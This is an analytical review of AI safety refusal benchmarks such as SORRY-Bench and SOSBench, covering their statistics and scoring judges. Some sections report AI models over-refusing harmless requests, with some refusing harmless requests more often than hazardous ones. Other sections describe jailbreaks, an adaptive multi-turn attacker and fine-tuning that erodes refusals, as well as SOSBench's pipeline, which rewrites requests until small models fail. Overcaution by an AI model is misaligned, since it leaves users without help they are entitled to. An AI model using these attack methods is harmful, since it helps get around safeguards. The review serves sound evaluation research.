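The published results cover 56 models from 2024 and earlier. They are dated, but they show the kind of differences the benchmark can detect. Fulfilment rates ranged from 5% for Claude 2.1 to 90% for an early Mistral 7B. The Claude 2 and Gemini 1.5 models stayed below 10%, and 27 of the 56 models, including GPT-4o, fell between 20% and 50%.

Newer versions of a model sometimes refused more requests and sometimes fewer. Llama's 70-billion-parameter chat model fulfilled 12% of requests in version 2 and 35% in version 3, while Google's rate fell from 33% for Gemini Pro to 7% for Gemini 1.5. GPT-3.5 Turbo fulfilled 27% in its June 2023 release, 11% that November, when users were complaining that it refused too much, and 16% in January 2024.

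A published policy probably explains one change. Most earlier GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 releases rejected most requests for advice on adult topics such as dating and sex, but GPT-4o, released in May 2024, answered most of them. In the same month OpenAI published its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, which permits such discussion but rules out writing erotica. GPT-4o refused all ten requests for sexually explicit content. Its behavior therefore matches the policy on both points, though the timing doesn't prove that the policy caused the change.

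A higher fulfilment rate does not necessarily mean that a model is more dangerous. GPT-4o answered 30% of the requests, compared with 11% for the November 2023 release of GPT-3.5 Turbo, even though Xie and colleagues say OpenAI put much more work into GPT-4o's safety. They attribute the increase mainly to deliberate permissiveness on adult topics, political and social controversies, and professional advice.

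Anyone who uses the score therefore has to decide which categories to count. On average, the 56 models answered 9% to 11% of requests in the three most refused categories: harassment, crimes involving children, and sexual crimes. They answered 74% to 80% in the three least refused: legal advice, promoting a religion, and promoting an ethical belief. Many developers would see no reason to refuse requests in these last three categories.

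The choice of categories can greatly affect the overall score, which is the share of requests a model answers. The hate-speech and crime categories contain 240 requests, and the other two domains contain 200. A model that refused all 240 and answered all 200 would score 45%, worse than GPT-4o. Claude 2.1 also refused all 240, but it scored 5% because it refused most of the others too. The dataset card recommends choosing categories to suit one's own policy and describes the first 24, on hate speech and crime, as the more prominent ones. Most readers would probably find a rate for those 24 alone more useful than the overall figure.

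Whether a model should refuse can also depend on context, but SORRY-Bench sends each request without any and always treats refusal as right. AIMS's *CASE-Bench* page describes a dataset that pairs each of the 450 requests in SORRY-Bench's first version with one safe and one unsafe context, and gives the majority view of about 21 people on each pairing.

### What ten requests can show about a category

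Having the same number of requests in every category makes the overall score fairer, but it leaves only ten for each. Suppose that a model answers one of the ten requests about fraud. Its measured rate is 10%. The exact 95% interval includes every true rate that would not make this result surprisingly low or surprisingly high. At the lower end, the chance of seeing one or more fulfilments has to be at least 2.5%:

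1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.3%

At the upper end, the chance of seeing one or none has to be at least 2.5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰ + 10p(1 − p)⁹ = 0.025, so p ≈ 45%

Given this result, the model might almost never help with fraud, or it might help nearly half the time. Even if it refused all ten requests, its true rate of helping could still be 31%.

Comparing a model's scores across the 44 categories can also mislead. If a model had a 30% chance of fulfilling each request, regardless of category, then by chance alone about one category would show no fulfilments and about two would show six or more out of ten. These differences could easily be mistaken for the model's strengths and weaknesses.

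A large change, such as a jump from one answer in ten to eight in ten, is still very unlikely to be luck. That is roughly the change described for adult-topic advice. Averages over all 56 models are also steadier because they rest on 560 replies per category, though those replies all respond to the same ten requests. For a single model, results for the four domains are more useful than results by category. The crime domain has 190 requests, so a 10% rate there has a margin of about 4 points either way.

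### Repeat runs and further training

Chance also affects the replies. A model set to vary its wording may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Xie and colleagues ran the benchmark three times on 26 open models and found that the overall scores varied little. Setting the temperature to 0 changed six models' scores by at most 5 points.

The system prompt and the format of the requests mattered more. A system prompt is a standing instruction that a developer places before the conversation. One that stressed safety as well as helpfulness lowered the rate by 8 to 16 points for five models, and one that mentioned only helpfulness lowered it by 2 to 11. Formatting the requests incorrectly can have a larger effect. It raised the rate from 14% to 44% for the smallest Llama 2 chat model but hardly changed it for the Llama 3 models.

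Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, used SORRY-Bench to study fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a developer's purposes. They trained two small open models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, each on two ordinary sets of questions and answers with all safety-related examples removed. They repeated every training run five times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines random choices such as the order of the examples. After each of five passes through the data, they saved a copy of the model and gave it the 440 plain requests.

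Fine-tuning raised the fulfilment rate in every case, although the training data contained nothing harmful. The size of the increase varied with the random seed. In the most extreme case, Llama models trained for four passes over the same data scored anywhere from 73% to 82%. Part of this spread comes from randomness in the replies, which were sampled at a temperature of 0.7. But for a model near 78%, that randomness alone would typically spread five runs over fewer than 5 points, so the seed probably made a real difference to the models. A researcher who trained one copy with a new safety method and one without could easily mistake a gap of this size for evidence that the method worked.

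Results also varied across repeated tests of a single fine-tuned copy, generally more than across repeated tests of the original model. Xie and colleagues' reassuring result from repeat runs may therefore not apply to models that have since been fine-tuned. A higher temperature raised the average rate for the Llama copies but made no clear difference for the Mistral ones. Fraser and colleagues recommend several runs before claiming that one model is safer than another, and suggest that five runs of one model can be more useful than one run each of five models.

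Training Llama on its own answers to the same questions, instead of the human-written ones, raised its fulfilment rate far less, and on one dataset the rate briefly fell. This suggests that the increase comes mainly from the new content or format of the human-written answers, rather than from the mechanics of training.

GPT-4o mini, by contrast, scored lower after fine-tuning through OpenAI's service. OpenAI's log listed a safety check on the finished model, so the company may have added protections that outsiders can't see. Partway through the work, OpenAI also flagged the researchers' account for generating political campaign material, almost certainly because of SORRY-Bench's category on political persuasion. The researchers dropped that category's ten requests and finished with the other 430, so their GPT-4o mini scores come from a slightly different test.

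Fraser and colleagues scored the replies to fulfilled hate-speech requests with Perspective API, a Google tool that estimates from 0 to 1 how likely a reader is to find a text toxic. The SORRY-Bench judge marked two fine-tuned models as fulfilling the same request for insults, but one reply scored 0.04 for toxicity and the other 0.90. Two models with equal fulfilment rates may therefore produce very different amounts of abuse.

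### The "saturated" label and results from 2026

Stanford AIMS lists SORRY-Bench as saturated, alongside an analysis of 7,200 replies from 31 models to 450 requests, which it describes as a sparse sample with human labels. Those numbers match the first version of the paper, for which Xie and colleagues hand-labelled 16 replies to each of 450 requests. AIMS's *Measurement Data Bank* consists of item-level results that other researchers released, so the analysis very probably uses the replies that Xie and colleagues collected to compare judges.

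If so, it is weak evidence about saturation today. The replies come from models of 2024 or earlier, many respond to coded or translated requests, and each model contributed only about 230 on average. Eight of the 31 models got the same verdict on every item, which may partly reflect how few items they had. The sample also doesn't look saturated in the ordinary sense, since about three in ten replies in the later version of the labelled set fulfilled the request.

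More recent evidence comes from Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, who gave eight safety benchmarks to as many as 192 models, including members of the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok families. Item response theory, which began in educational testing, estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each question together. In their version, the chance that a model gives the safe reply to an item is

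P = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the model's tendency to give safe replies, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the item separates models just above that difficulty from models just below it. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

Stanford's analysis uses a simpler form, the Rasch model, which assumes that every item distinguishes between models equally well. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested that assumption and rejected it for all eight benchmarks. Discrimination varied by roughly a factor of ten within each benchmark. Some SORRY-Bench requests therefore distinguish between models far better than others, even though all requests count equally in the fulfilment rate.

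They removed items that had no valid answers, that every model refused, or that every model fulfilled, and 438 of the 440 SORRY-Bench requests remained. This is limited evidence against calling the whole list saturated, because a single differing verdict among 192 models was enough to keep an item, and some of those models had as few as a billion parameters. The list could still fail to separate the best current models from one another.

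Models' estimated abilities on SORRY-Bench and HarmBench correlated at 0.89, so the two benchmarks rank models in much the same order. Both correlated negatively, between −0.67 and −0.77, with performance on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that look harmful, so models that refuse more of SORRY-Bench tend to refuse more harmless requests too. Xie and colleagues recommend running a test of excessive refusal alongside SORRY-Bench.

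Some parts of the list are probably more saturated than others. Claude 2.1 refused all 240 requests about hate speech and crime, so by 2024 the strictest models had no room to improve on that part. Differences among strict models since then are more likely to come from the other 200 requests, where companies disagree about what a model should refuse.

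## SOSBench: 3,000 requests drawn from hazard regulations

SORRY-Bench spreads 440 requests over 44 kinds of harm, while SOSBench has 3,000 requests about one kind, the misuse of science. It has 500 requests in each of six fields: biology, chemistry, medicine, pharmacology, physics and psychology. Jiang and colleagues released it in May 2025 and published it at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

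Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) introduced a different benchmark with nearly the same name in *Style Outweighs Substance*. Their SOS-Bench, the Substance Over Style Benchmark, combines 19 existing tests of knowledge, instruction-following and safety. They wanted an alternative to judges that pick the better of two chatbot replies, because they suspected that such judges reward style. They asked four model judges for an overall verdict and for separate ratings of style, safety, correctness and other qualities. Style ratings had a correlation of 0.999 with the overall score, compared with 0.73 for safety ratings. In another experiment, rewriting a model's replies in a sarcastic tone cut its score by 96%, while putting a factual error in each reply cut it by only 13%. The rest of this section covers the scientific benchmark, whose judge instead checks one reply at a time against a written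 policy.

### From regulations to requests

Jiang and colleagues began with terms from official lists. For chemistry, they took the substances with the highest ratings for both flammability and instability in a US fire-safety standard. Physics uses international rules on transporting radioactive material and US laws on weapons and arms exports. Pharmacology uses US lists of controlled and commonly abused drugs. Biology uses US quarantine rules and the World Health Organization's chapter on infectious diseases, and medicine and psychology use its other chapters and the American manual of mental disorders. (Those last sources are for diagnosis, so a "hazard term" in medicine may be an ordinary illness or a part of the body, and the harm has to come from the rest of the request.)

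SOSBench then added technical synonyms, so that a model would need some expertise to recognise the hazard. A public chemistry database supplied formulas, trade names and street names for chemicals and drugs. It listed 91 synonyms for one well-known explosive.

Next, they put the terms into request templates, taking some from AdvBench and writing others based on real incidents. This produced a large pool, but many requests were repetitive or trivial, so they had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, vary the wording while keeping the technical term in each. They told it to avoid alarming words, so that a request would look ordinary to a layperson and harmful to an expert, deliberately unlike AdvBench's openly criminal requests.

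Each request then went to three small models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Llama Guard 3, a guardrail model (a separate classifier that screens requests or replies for harmful content), judged their replies. A request p received a score s(p) from 0 to 3, the number of small models that gave a harmful reply. The coverage level of a term t is the best score among all the requests that contain it:

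c(t) = max s(p)

A term is fully covered when c(t) = 3, which means that a single request has made all three models fail. Three requests that each defeat a different model are not enough. Until a term is fully covered, the program can keep picking it at random and choosing one of its requests to rewrite, with probability

(s(p) + 1) / Σ(s(p′) + 1)

where the sum runs over all requests with that term. Suppose that a term has three requests with scores of 0, 1 and 2. The program picks them with probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, so it favours the most promising one without giving up on the others. If the rewritten version scores 3, the program stops working on that term. The project website describes a looser rule, under which one violation by any model is enough.

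Jiang and colleagues excluded a term if none of the small models gave a harmful reply to any version of a request about it. Finally, they inspected the pool by hand and sampled 500 requests per field. In GPT-4.1's later difficulty ratings, 57% of the requests needed graduate-level or professional knowledge to answer, but 28% named the hazard in plain language, a lot for a benchmark meant to test expert vocabulary.

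### What the pipeline builds in

SOSBench inherits some of AdvBench's content. Jiang and colleagues found their AdvBench templates by searching for keywords, such as words related to explosives. AdvBench has 24 requests for bomb-making instructions, so such a search would return many nearly identical templates. The rewriting step was meant to fix this, and it probably largely did.

The evidence that SOSBench is more varied is a two-dimensional map of 300 requests each from SOSBench, AdvBench and StrongREJECT, with similar texts placed close together. SOSBench's requests cover much more of the map. But they name many different diseases, drugs and chemicals, which would spread them out even if they all asked for the same few things. Counting near-duplicates after removing the technical terms would be a better test.

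The second built-in feature is the choice of small models. While AdvBench consists of requests that models of 2023 already refused, SOSBench consists largely of requests about terms on which weak models of 2024 failed, so some of its difficulty comes from the selection. The pipeline tends to discard requests that even weak models refuse, so GPT-4.1 violating policy on half the items doesn't mean it would help with half of all harmful scientific requests.

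A small model can give a harmless reply because it doesn't know the answer. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that stronger models might not know it either, but the selection may also remove requests that only a strong model can answer. Those requests matter most for judging how much danger a new model adds. Llama Guard probably flags many confident wrong answers as harmful, which would keep some of these requests in.

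Newer models in the same families as the three small models might also do worse than other models, because they may share the same blind spots. The results are inconclusive. Qwen3 235B and Gemma 3 27B both had violation rates above 80%, but so did Grok 3 and DeepSeek-R1, which come from other developers.

### A judge that rarely misses and often overreacts

GPT-5 judges the final results using a long written policy. A reply violates the policy if it gives usable help, such as steps, quantities or ways to obtain restricted materials. Adopting the request's harmful aim is also a violation, even without instructions, for instance by making a disease sound attractive. The policy allows warnings, critical analysis, encyclopedic facts and refusals that offer safe, general guidance. This suits models trained with OpenAI's safe-completions better than a simple check for refusal would. The policy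 is not entirely consistent, though, because it also counts any direct compliance as a violation, even when the reply is framed as educational.

To choose the judge, Jiang and colleagues took 1,200 replies from six models. Llama Guard had classified half of the replies as unsafe. They labelled the replies themselves without seeing Llama Guard's labels, and dropped the ones they were unsure about. GPT-5's labels matched theirs on 85.2% of the remaining replies, and Llama Guard's matched on 84.9%.

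The paper gives accuracy, a correlation and an F1 score (which combines how many violations a judge catches with how many of its alarms are right) for eight judges. All of these figures fit a final set of 1,130 replies, of which people marked 641 as unsafe. That makes it possible to work out each judge's errors:

| Judge | Unsafe replies it caught | Safe replies it wrongly flagged | Share of all replies it called unsafe |
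|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 57% |
| GPT-5 | 98% | 31% | 69% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99% | 35% | 71% |
| Llama Guard | 80% | 9% | 50% |
| Keyword matching | 76% | 52% | 65% |

GPT-5 judges four more replies correctly than Llama Guard. Llama Guard misses a fifth of the violations, while GPT-5 misses almost none but wrongly flags nearly a third of the safe replies. Cohen's kappa for GPT-5 works out to about 0.69, compared with 0.81 for SORRY-Bench's judge on that benchmark's requests.

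SOSBench's violation rates are therefore probably too high compared with its own human labels. If the same error rates applied to all of GPT-4.1's replies, its 50.3% violation rate would correspond to a true rate of about 29%. This estimate is too crude to use as a correction, because the labelled replies were not a random sample and, as with SORRY-Bench's judge, most of the errors probably fall on ambiguous replies. Dropping the unsure cases also made every judge look better than it would in real use, where it has to classify every reply.

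The judge has changed since the first version of the paper. The *SOS BENCH* page in Inspect Evals, a UK government collection of ready-to-run tests, quotes that version's finding that GPT-4.1 was the best judge, and the test still uses GPT-4.1 by default. A new score may therefore come from a different judge than the published ones. The paper also gives DeepSeek-R1 a rate of 84.9% in the abstract and results but 79.1% in the conclusion, apparently left over from an earlier draft.

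### Results for 26 models

The violation rates run from 10.6% for Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning to 87.8% for a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. This table gives nine of the 26 models, in percent:

| Model | Biol. | Chem. | Med. | Pharm. | Phys. | Psych. | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, reasoning | 5.6 | 15.8 | 12.6 | 11.2 | 11.0 | 7.2 | 10.6 |
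| GPT-5 | 10.8 | 12.2 | 33.2 | 41.8 | 10.4 | 14.2 | 20.4 |
| o3 | 15.6 | 15.2 | 37.2 | 42.4 | 11.4 | 19.6 | 23.6 |
| GPT-4o | 30.6 | 25.4 | 47.6 | 67.6 | 19.4 | 39.6 | 38.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.4 | 34.2 | 49.2 | 63.4 | 46.6 | 29.4 | 43.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 37.4 | 31.4 | 57.0 | 85.0 | 41.0 | 49.8 | 50.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.8 | 54.0 | 54.6 | 81.2 | 51.6 | 44.6 | 54.5 |
| Grok 3 | 89.4 | 63.8 | 86.0 | 95.4 | 80.4 | 89.0 | 84.0 |
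| DeepSeek-R1 | 81.4 | 83.4 | 80.6 | 96.4 | 87.2 | 80.6 | 84.9 |

These differences are far too large to be chance, since each field has 500 items and its score has a margin of error of at most about 4 points either way. SOSBench also distinguishes between models that AdvBench could not. Jiang and colleagues note that GPT-4.1 can score as low as zero on AdvBench.

Pharmacology had the highest violation rate for 24 of the 26 models. The average rate was 68%, compared with 42% in chemistry. Jiang and colleagues suggest that earlier benchmarks neglected the field, so developers did too. Another possible reason is that many controlled drugs are also ordinary medicines, so models are more likely to treat questions about them as legitimate.

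The newest models in these results are from August 2025, and the conference version added no later ones. Scores were already falling quickly, from 50.3% for GPT-4.1 in April 2025 to 20.4% for GPT-5 four months later. The strictest models may well score close to zero by now.

Larger models often did better. Llama 4 Maverick had a rate of 34.8%, compared with 58.1% for the smaller Scout, and the rate for models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output fell from 94.8% at 1.5 billion parameters to 87.8% at 70 billion. The rate for Google's Gemma 3 hardly changed with size and was slightly worse for the largest version. Jiang and colleagues hypothesize that increasing a model's size improves both its knowledge and its ability to refuse, and that its score depends on which grows faster. This hypothesis would fit almost any pattern of results, including this one.

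Turning on extended reasoning cut Claude 3.7 Sonnet's policy-violation rate from 42.7% to 14.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 23.7% to 10.6%. A larger reasoning allowance lowered the rate slightly for two models that hide their reasoning, but raised it for two that show it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 mini. The judge evaluates visible reasoning as part of the reply, so a reply can violate the policy even if its final answer is harmless. Reasoning models also had a limit of 5,120 tokens, ten times that of other models, which gave them more room to produce harmful content.

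Six models with extra training in science or medicine had rates between 59.3% and 91.5%. BioMistral, a small biomedical model, had the highest. To explain these rates, Jiang and colleagues suggest that training on specialist texts can make a model refuse less, as Fraser and colleagues also found for ordinary texts, and that developers who start from a model that doesn't refuse may not train it to refuse enough. They did not compare each specialised model with the exact model it came from, so the results can't show how much specialisation raised the rates.

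SOSBench also tested models from which other researchers had tried to remove hazardous knowledge. For Mixtral, an open model, this lowered the violation rate in biology from 79.2% to 57.2%, but the overall rate fell only from 80.6% to 77.5%. The model also did slightly worse on a general knowledge test.

A low score could reflect ignorance, as it did for some models on SORRY-Bench's coded requests. To check this, Jiang and colleagues asked five models whether they knew enough about the terms in the requests to answer harmless questions about them. The models answered yes for most of the requests to which they had given safe replies. A model's account of its own knowledge is weak evidence, but it suggests that most of these replies were refusals rather than failures to understand the request.

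### The 300-item version and a test with jailbreaks

SOSBench-Lite is a random tenth of the full set, with 50 requests per field. Models' scores on the two sets have a correlation of 0.997, which is about what any random tenth would achieve. The 26 models' scores have a standard deviation of about 26 points, and the chance error from using 300 of the 3,000 requests is only 2 or 3 points, so the order of the models hardly changes.

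A high correlation doesn't guarantee that the scores match, because a short test that scored every model ten points too low would still correlate perfectly. In the paper's jailbreak experiments, which used the short version, Qwen3 235B had a rate of 72% without any jailbreak, against 83.8% on the full list, and Llama 4 Maverick had 28% against 34.8%. Those runs may have used the earlier judge, which could explain the gap. Either way, the short version seems reliable for ranking very different models but less reliable for reporting a rate.

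The same experiments show that a non-adaptive test can miss a model's weaknesses. Three fixed jailbreaks raised Llama 4 Maverick's rate from 28% to between 80% and 88%, but they barely affected OpenAI's o4-mini, whose rate went from 23% to between 19% and 30%. Jiang and colleagues then used GPT-4.1 as an attacker that could respond to refusals over several turns. Against this attacker, o4-mini's rate was 95%, as bad as that of the other three models tested. GPT-4.1 also scored these conversations, so the figure is not strictly comparable with the others, but the change in scoring probably doesn't explain most of the increase.

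### Objections from two rival benchmarks

Two teams at the Shanghai AI Laboratory have made the most detailed criticism. They share at least one author, and each has its own benchmark to promote. *SafeSci* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduced about 250,000 questions in seven fields. *SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) introduced 2,400 hazardous and 600 harmless requests in 12 fields.

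Both teams distrust model judges. Li and colleagues had three doctoral students with relevant expertise rate the harm in replies to 173 requests on a scale from 1 to 5. Rating each reply took about an hour and a half. The raters agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure of agreement similar to kappa) of 0.57. They agreed much more on the narrower questions of whether someone could carry out the instructions (0.81) and whether the reply added to what is already public (0.77).

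This is good evidence that "harmful" is too vague to rate as a single quantity. It applies less directly to SOSBench, whose judge gives a yes-or-no verdict under a detailed policy. Jiang and colleagues can also reply that they checked their judge against people, though the false alarms weaken this defence. They accept part of the criticism in their conclusion and propose replacing the yes-or-no verdict with one that accounts for severity.

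The rivals have not escaped the problem either. Zhu and colleagues avoid a judge by using questions with fixed answers, but only when they test safety knowledge. For dangerous requests, they still need someone or something to decide whether the model refused. Li and colleagues multiply their two narrower ratings, added together, by a severity level for the request:

score = H × R × (E + N) / 8

H is the severity from 1 to 5, R is 0 for a refusal and 1 otherwise, and E and N are the ratings for usability and new information, from 1 to 4. The automatic version agrees with the experts' combined score much better than older judges do, with a weighted kappa of 0.77 against 0.41 for the next best. But the experts' combined score uses the same formula and severity levels, so the comparison favours the new method.

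Another complaint is that existing scientific benchmarks fill templates with hazardous terms and so test shallow knowledge. The rewriting step in Jiang and colleagues' pipeline is meant to address this by moving away from the templates. Zhu and colleagues built over 90% of their own questions from templates. Li and colleagues combine each hazard with a stage of misuse and a technical obstacle, which is a more elaborate template.

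Li and colleagues' related criticism, that SOSBench leans towards less serious harm, is stronger. Their example is a request to promote home remedies for a disease. One example proves little, and three language models assigned most of the severity levels, but SOSBench's own breakdown supports this criticism. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 sort the requests by type of risk: 41% concern illegal behaviour, 26% unlicensed advice and high-risk decisions, 15% misinformation, 12% self-harm, and only 4% violence and terrorism. By type of task, 37% ask for harmful writing and 24% for instructions. Jiang and colleagues could fairly answer that false medical claims also hurt people, and probably reach far more of them than weapons do. Even so, DeepSeek-R1's 84.9% does not mean that it would help build weapons 85% of the time.

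The last objection is that harm depends on context. Zhu and colleagues found that scientists in different fields disagreed about which questions a model should refuse, and they argue that the decision to refuse should depend on the situation. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a biology benchmark, describes the boundary between dangerous and beneficial knowledge in that field as exceptionally narrow. SOSBench gives no context and has no harmless requests for comparison. Jiang and colleagues would probably reply that every request was written to be harmful, and that their policy lets a model interpret an ambiguous request in a harmless sense. That policy protects a model from being failed unfairly, but it doesn't help detect a model that refuses too much.

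Excessive refusal is common in this area. On Zhu and colleagues' questions about safety knowledge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 42% overall and 93% in biology, while GPT-5.2 refused 6% overall. Li and colleagues' results cover newer models and both kinds of request:

| Model | Hazardous requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Average harm score when not refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 82.2% | 16.8% | 3.37 |
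| Grok 4.1 Fast | 81.4% | 18.3% | 3.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.6% | 56.7% | 1.95 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.0% | 22.8% | 2.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.5% | 74.8% | 1.98 |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.8% | 26.0% | 1.78 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17.5% | 26.5% | 1.91 |

Only the broad pattern in these results is worth relying on, because some of the numbers are odd. Three models refused harmless requests more often than hazardous ones. For five of the seven models, the harm score is slightly higher than the published formula would give even if every request had the highest severity.

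That pattern is still informative. OpenAI trained o3 to either answer or refuse, and it refuses most hazardous requests but gives damaging answers to the rest. The newer GPT-5 models seldom refuse, but their answers contain much less harmful content, which is the goal of safe-completions. A test that counted only refusals would rate GPT-5.4 as far more dangerous than o3. SOSBench's judge evaluates the content of each reply, so it can rate such a model more fairly, provided it doesn't mistake a cautious general answer for a violation.

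Li and colleagues also tested o3 Deep Research, a version that searches the web and writes long reports. It refused 45.0% of the hazardous requests, while o3 alone refused 82.2%. Jiang and colleagues tested models without search or other tools, which they list as a limitation.

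## How the three classifications of harm differ

AdvBench, SORRY-Bench and SOSBench each report what share of harmful requests a model answers, but their makers chose the requests on very different grounds.

| | AdvBench | SORRY-Bench | SOSBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of classification | Loose themes, no categories | 44 topics in four domains | Six scientific fields |
| Source of authority | The authors | Ten earlier datasets, which the authors merged and revised | Regulations, safety standards and diagnostic manuals |
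| Balance | None attempted | 10 requests per topic, 50 to 190 per domain | 500 requests per field |
| Knowledge needed to recognise the harm | Very little | Little, for most requests | Technical vocabulary for 72% of requests |
| Barely covered | Professional advice, political and religious persuasion, biological weapons | Scientific hazards | Hate speech, fraud, privacy, sexual content, hacking |

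The 72% comes from GPT-4.1's difficulty ratings. The model rated 62% of SOSBench's requests as naming the hazard by a technical term, formula or code, and another 10% as needing specialist knowledge to recognise the hazard.

SORRY-Bench divides its 440 requests into four domains. Help with crimes and civil wrongs has 190 requests (43%), potentially inappropriate topics has 150 (34%), and hate speech and potentially unqualified advice have 50 each (11% each). Xie and colleagues drew most of the crime topics from US law. The advice domain covers medicine, finance, law, government decisions and dangerous machinery.

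### What each list barely touches

Because AdvBench has no categories, other researchers have had to sort its requests themselves. *Turning Logic Against Itself* (2025) hand-sorts 150 requests from AdvBench and two other sets: 111 concern illegal activity or fraud, 27 physical harm, 10 hate, harassment or violence, and 2 malware or privacy. These counts are only a rough guide to AdvBench because they mix three sources. The figure for malware and privacy also looks misleading, since 129 of AdvBench's 520 items are requests for working code. The researchers probably filed most hacking requests under illegal activity.

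AdvBench has clearer gaps in other areas. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023) points out that AdvBench lacks requests about many large-scale risks, including biological weapons. The benchmark's themes also leave out professional advice and political campaigning. Xie and colleagues name three earlier studies that tested legal advice or campaigning, and AdvBench is not among them.

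SORRY-Bench covers those subjects but has few requests about science. Drugs, bombs, guns, and biological and nuclear weapons all fall under one topic, illegal manufacturing and distribution, which has only ten requests. Answering all ten would raise a model's fulfilment rate by only 2.3 percentage points. A few other topics, such as environmental crime and medical advice, also involve science, but SOSBench has 500 requests on pharmacology alone.

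SOSBench's gaps are partly deliberate. Jiang and colleagues argue that chemistry, for example, rarely involves fraud, privacy or sexual content, and that requests combining them would be contrived. They therefore gave each scientific field the same number of requests but did not balance the types of risk, which are very unevenly represented. SOSBench is so long, though, that even its 12% share on self-harm comes to about 360 requests, compared with ten in SORRY-Bench's self-harm topic.

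### How categories become weights

A benchmark's overall rate is a weighted average of the rates in its categories:

rate = (n₁r₁ + n₂r₂ + … + nₖrₖ) / n

Here n₁ is the number of requests in the first category, r₁ is the share of them that the model answers, and n is the total number of requests. A category with more requests counts for more, even if no one intended it to.

The ten older datasets behind SORRY-Bench had about a third as many requests on self-harm as on fraud. In a pool of 300 fraud requests and 100 self-harm requests, a model that refuses only the fraud requests would answer 25% of the pool, while a model that refuses only the self-harm requests would answer 75%. With equal numbers of each, both models would answer 50%.

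Giving each topic the same number of requests is fairer, but a topic's weight still depends on how someone chose to divide the topics. If SORRY-Bench had split legal advice into tenancy, tax and employment, with ten requests each, legal advice would have counted roughly three times as much.

A model might answer every request in the five categories of unqualified professional advice and refuse everything else. It would score 50/440, or 11.4%, on SORRY-Bench and close to 0% on AdvBench, which has hardly any such requests. A developer that permits this kind of advice can drop the five categories, as Xie and colleagues allow, and report 0/390. Averaging SORRY-Bench's four domains equally would give 25%. The model's replies are the same in each case, and the scores differ because of which requests each calculation counts as harmful and how much weight it gives them.

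SOSBench's result is harder to predict. About 26% of its requests concern unlicensed advice and high-risk decisions, so the model could score from near zero to about a quarter, depending on whether it treats them as requests for ordinary advice.

More worryingly, a second model that refuses all requests for advice but answers every request in five criminal categories, including fraud and malware, would also score 11.4% on SORRY-Bench. Without the advice categories, the first model would score 0% and the second 12.8%.

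Which of two real models looks safer can depend on the benchmark, possibly because the requests differ. The SORRY-Bench paper compares its results with published scores from other benchmarks. On SORRY-Bench, the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 10.7% of requests and the GPT-4 preview from the same month answered 25.0%, which makes GPT-3.5 look much safer. The order was reversed on HarmBench, where GPT-3.5 answered 33.0% and GPT-4 answered 9.3%, and on SALAD-Bench, a set of about 21,000 requests, where they answered 11.4% and 6.5%. The judges and settings also differed, so the choice of requests may not be the whole explanation.

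### Who should decide what is harmful

SORRY-Bench has narrow categories that each user can switch off, so one dataset can serve companies with different policies. The danger is that a developer will choose its categories after seeing the results.

Excluding whole domains can also be crude. The published examples of unqualified advice include requests for help with a lease and high blood pressure, but also requests about spying on allied countries and secretly bypassing a machine's safety device. A developer that drops the domain because it allows its model to give ordinary legal and medical advice also drops the last two. A simple safeguard would be to publish all 44 category rates beside any selected total, so that readers could recalculate it.

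Jiang and colleagues base SOSBench's classification on official documents instead. The best argument for this is that someone outside the AI industry, with some public responsibility, has already decided that the hazard matters, and anyone can look up that decision. But the documents cover substances, shipments and diagnoses, not chatbot replies. Medicine and psychology, which make up a third of SOSBench, are based entirely on diagnostic manuals, which do not prohibit anything. One of the two sources for pharmacology is a US schedule of drugs with accepted medical uses and moderate to low potential for abuse. The researchers still had to use their own judgement to turn a listed term into a harmful request.

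Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their sources are mainly American or international and may not reflect standards elsewhere. A fixed list also keeps its original rules even if the law later changes.

A third way to classify harm is by company policy. Chao and colleagues chose JailbreakBench's categories with reference to OpenAI's rules. Such a benchmark can test whether a model does what its developer promised, and the developer would find it hard to dismiss a failure by its own standard. However, a company could improve its score by loosening its policy, and a pass doesn't show that the policy was good.

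Company policies are also a poor basis for comparing companies. Gemini 1.5 Flash refused every request in SORRY-Bench's advice domain, which fits Google's policy of avoiding advice that could harm users' health, safety or finances. Most other models gave legal advice freely, and each model may have been following its own developer's rules.

These approaches overlap in practice, since Xie and colleagues used US law and company policies as well as older datasets to arrange their domains. The most workable compromise for comparing models is probably to score them on a fixed set of harms that nearly every developer prohibits, and to score the disputed topics separately.

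The people whom the harm would affect have no say in any of the three classifications. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, cite research in which different groups rated the same replies differently. For instance, men found them less toxic than women did. A majority vote hides such disagreements, so a benchmark that uses one adopts the larger group's view of harm. Yu and colleagues accept that consulting affected communities takes a lot of effort. It also would not settle what to do when the communities disagree.

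### Request lists and risk management

Engineers usually describe a risk by how likely something is to go wrong and how bad the result would be. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks to see how well they measure either. They searched conference papers and preprints for the word "benchmark" with terms such as "safety", "fairness" or "privacy", then checked the abstracts by hand. They classified the benchmarks in batches and found no new patterns after 160, but continued to 210 to make sure. A second author checked each classification.

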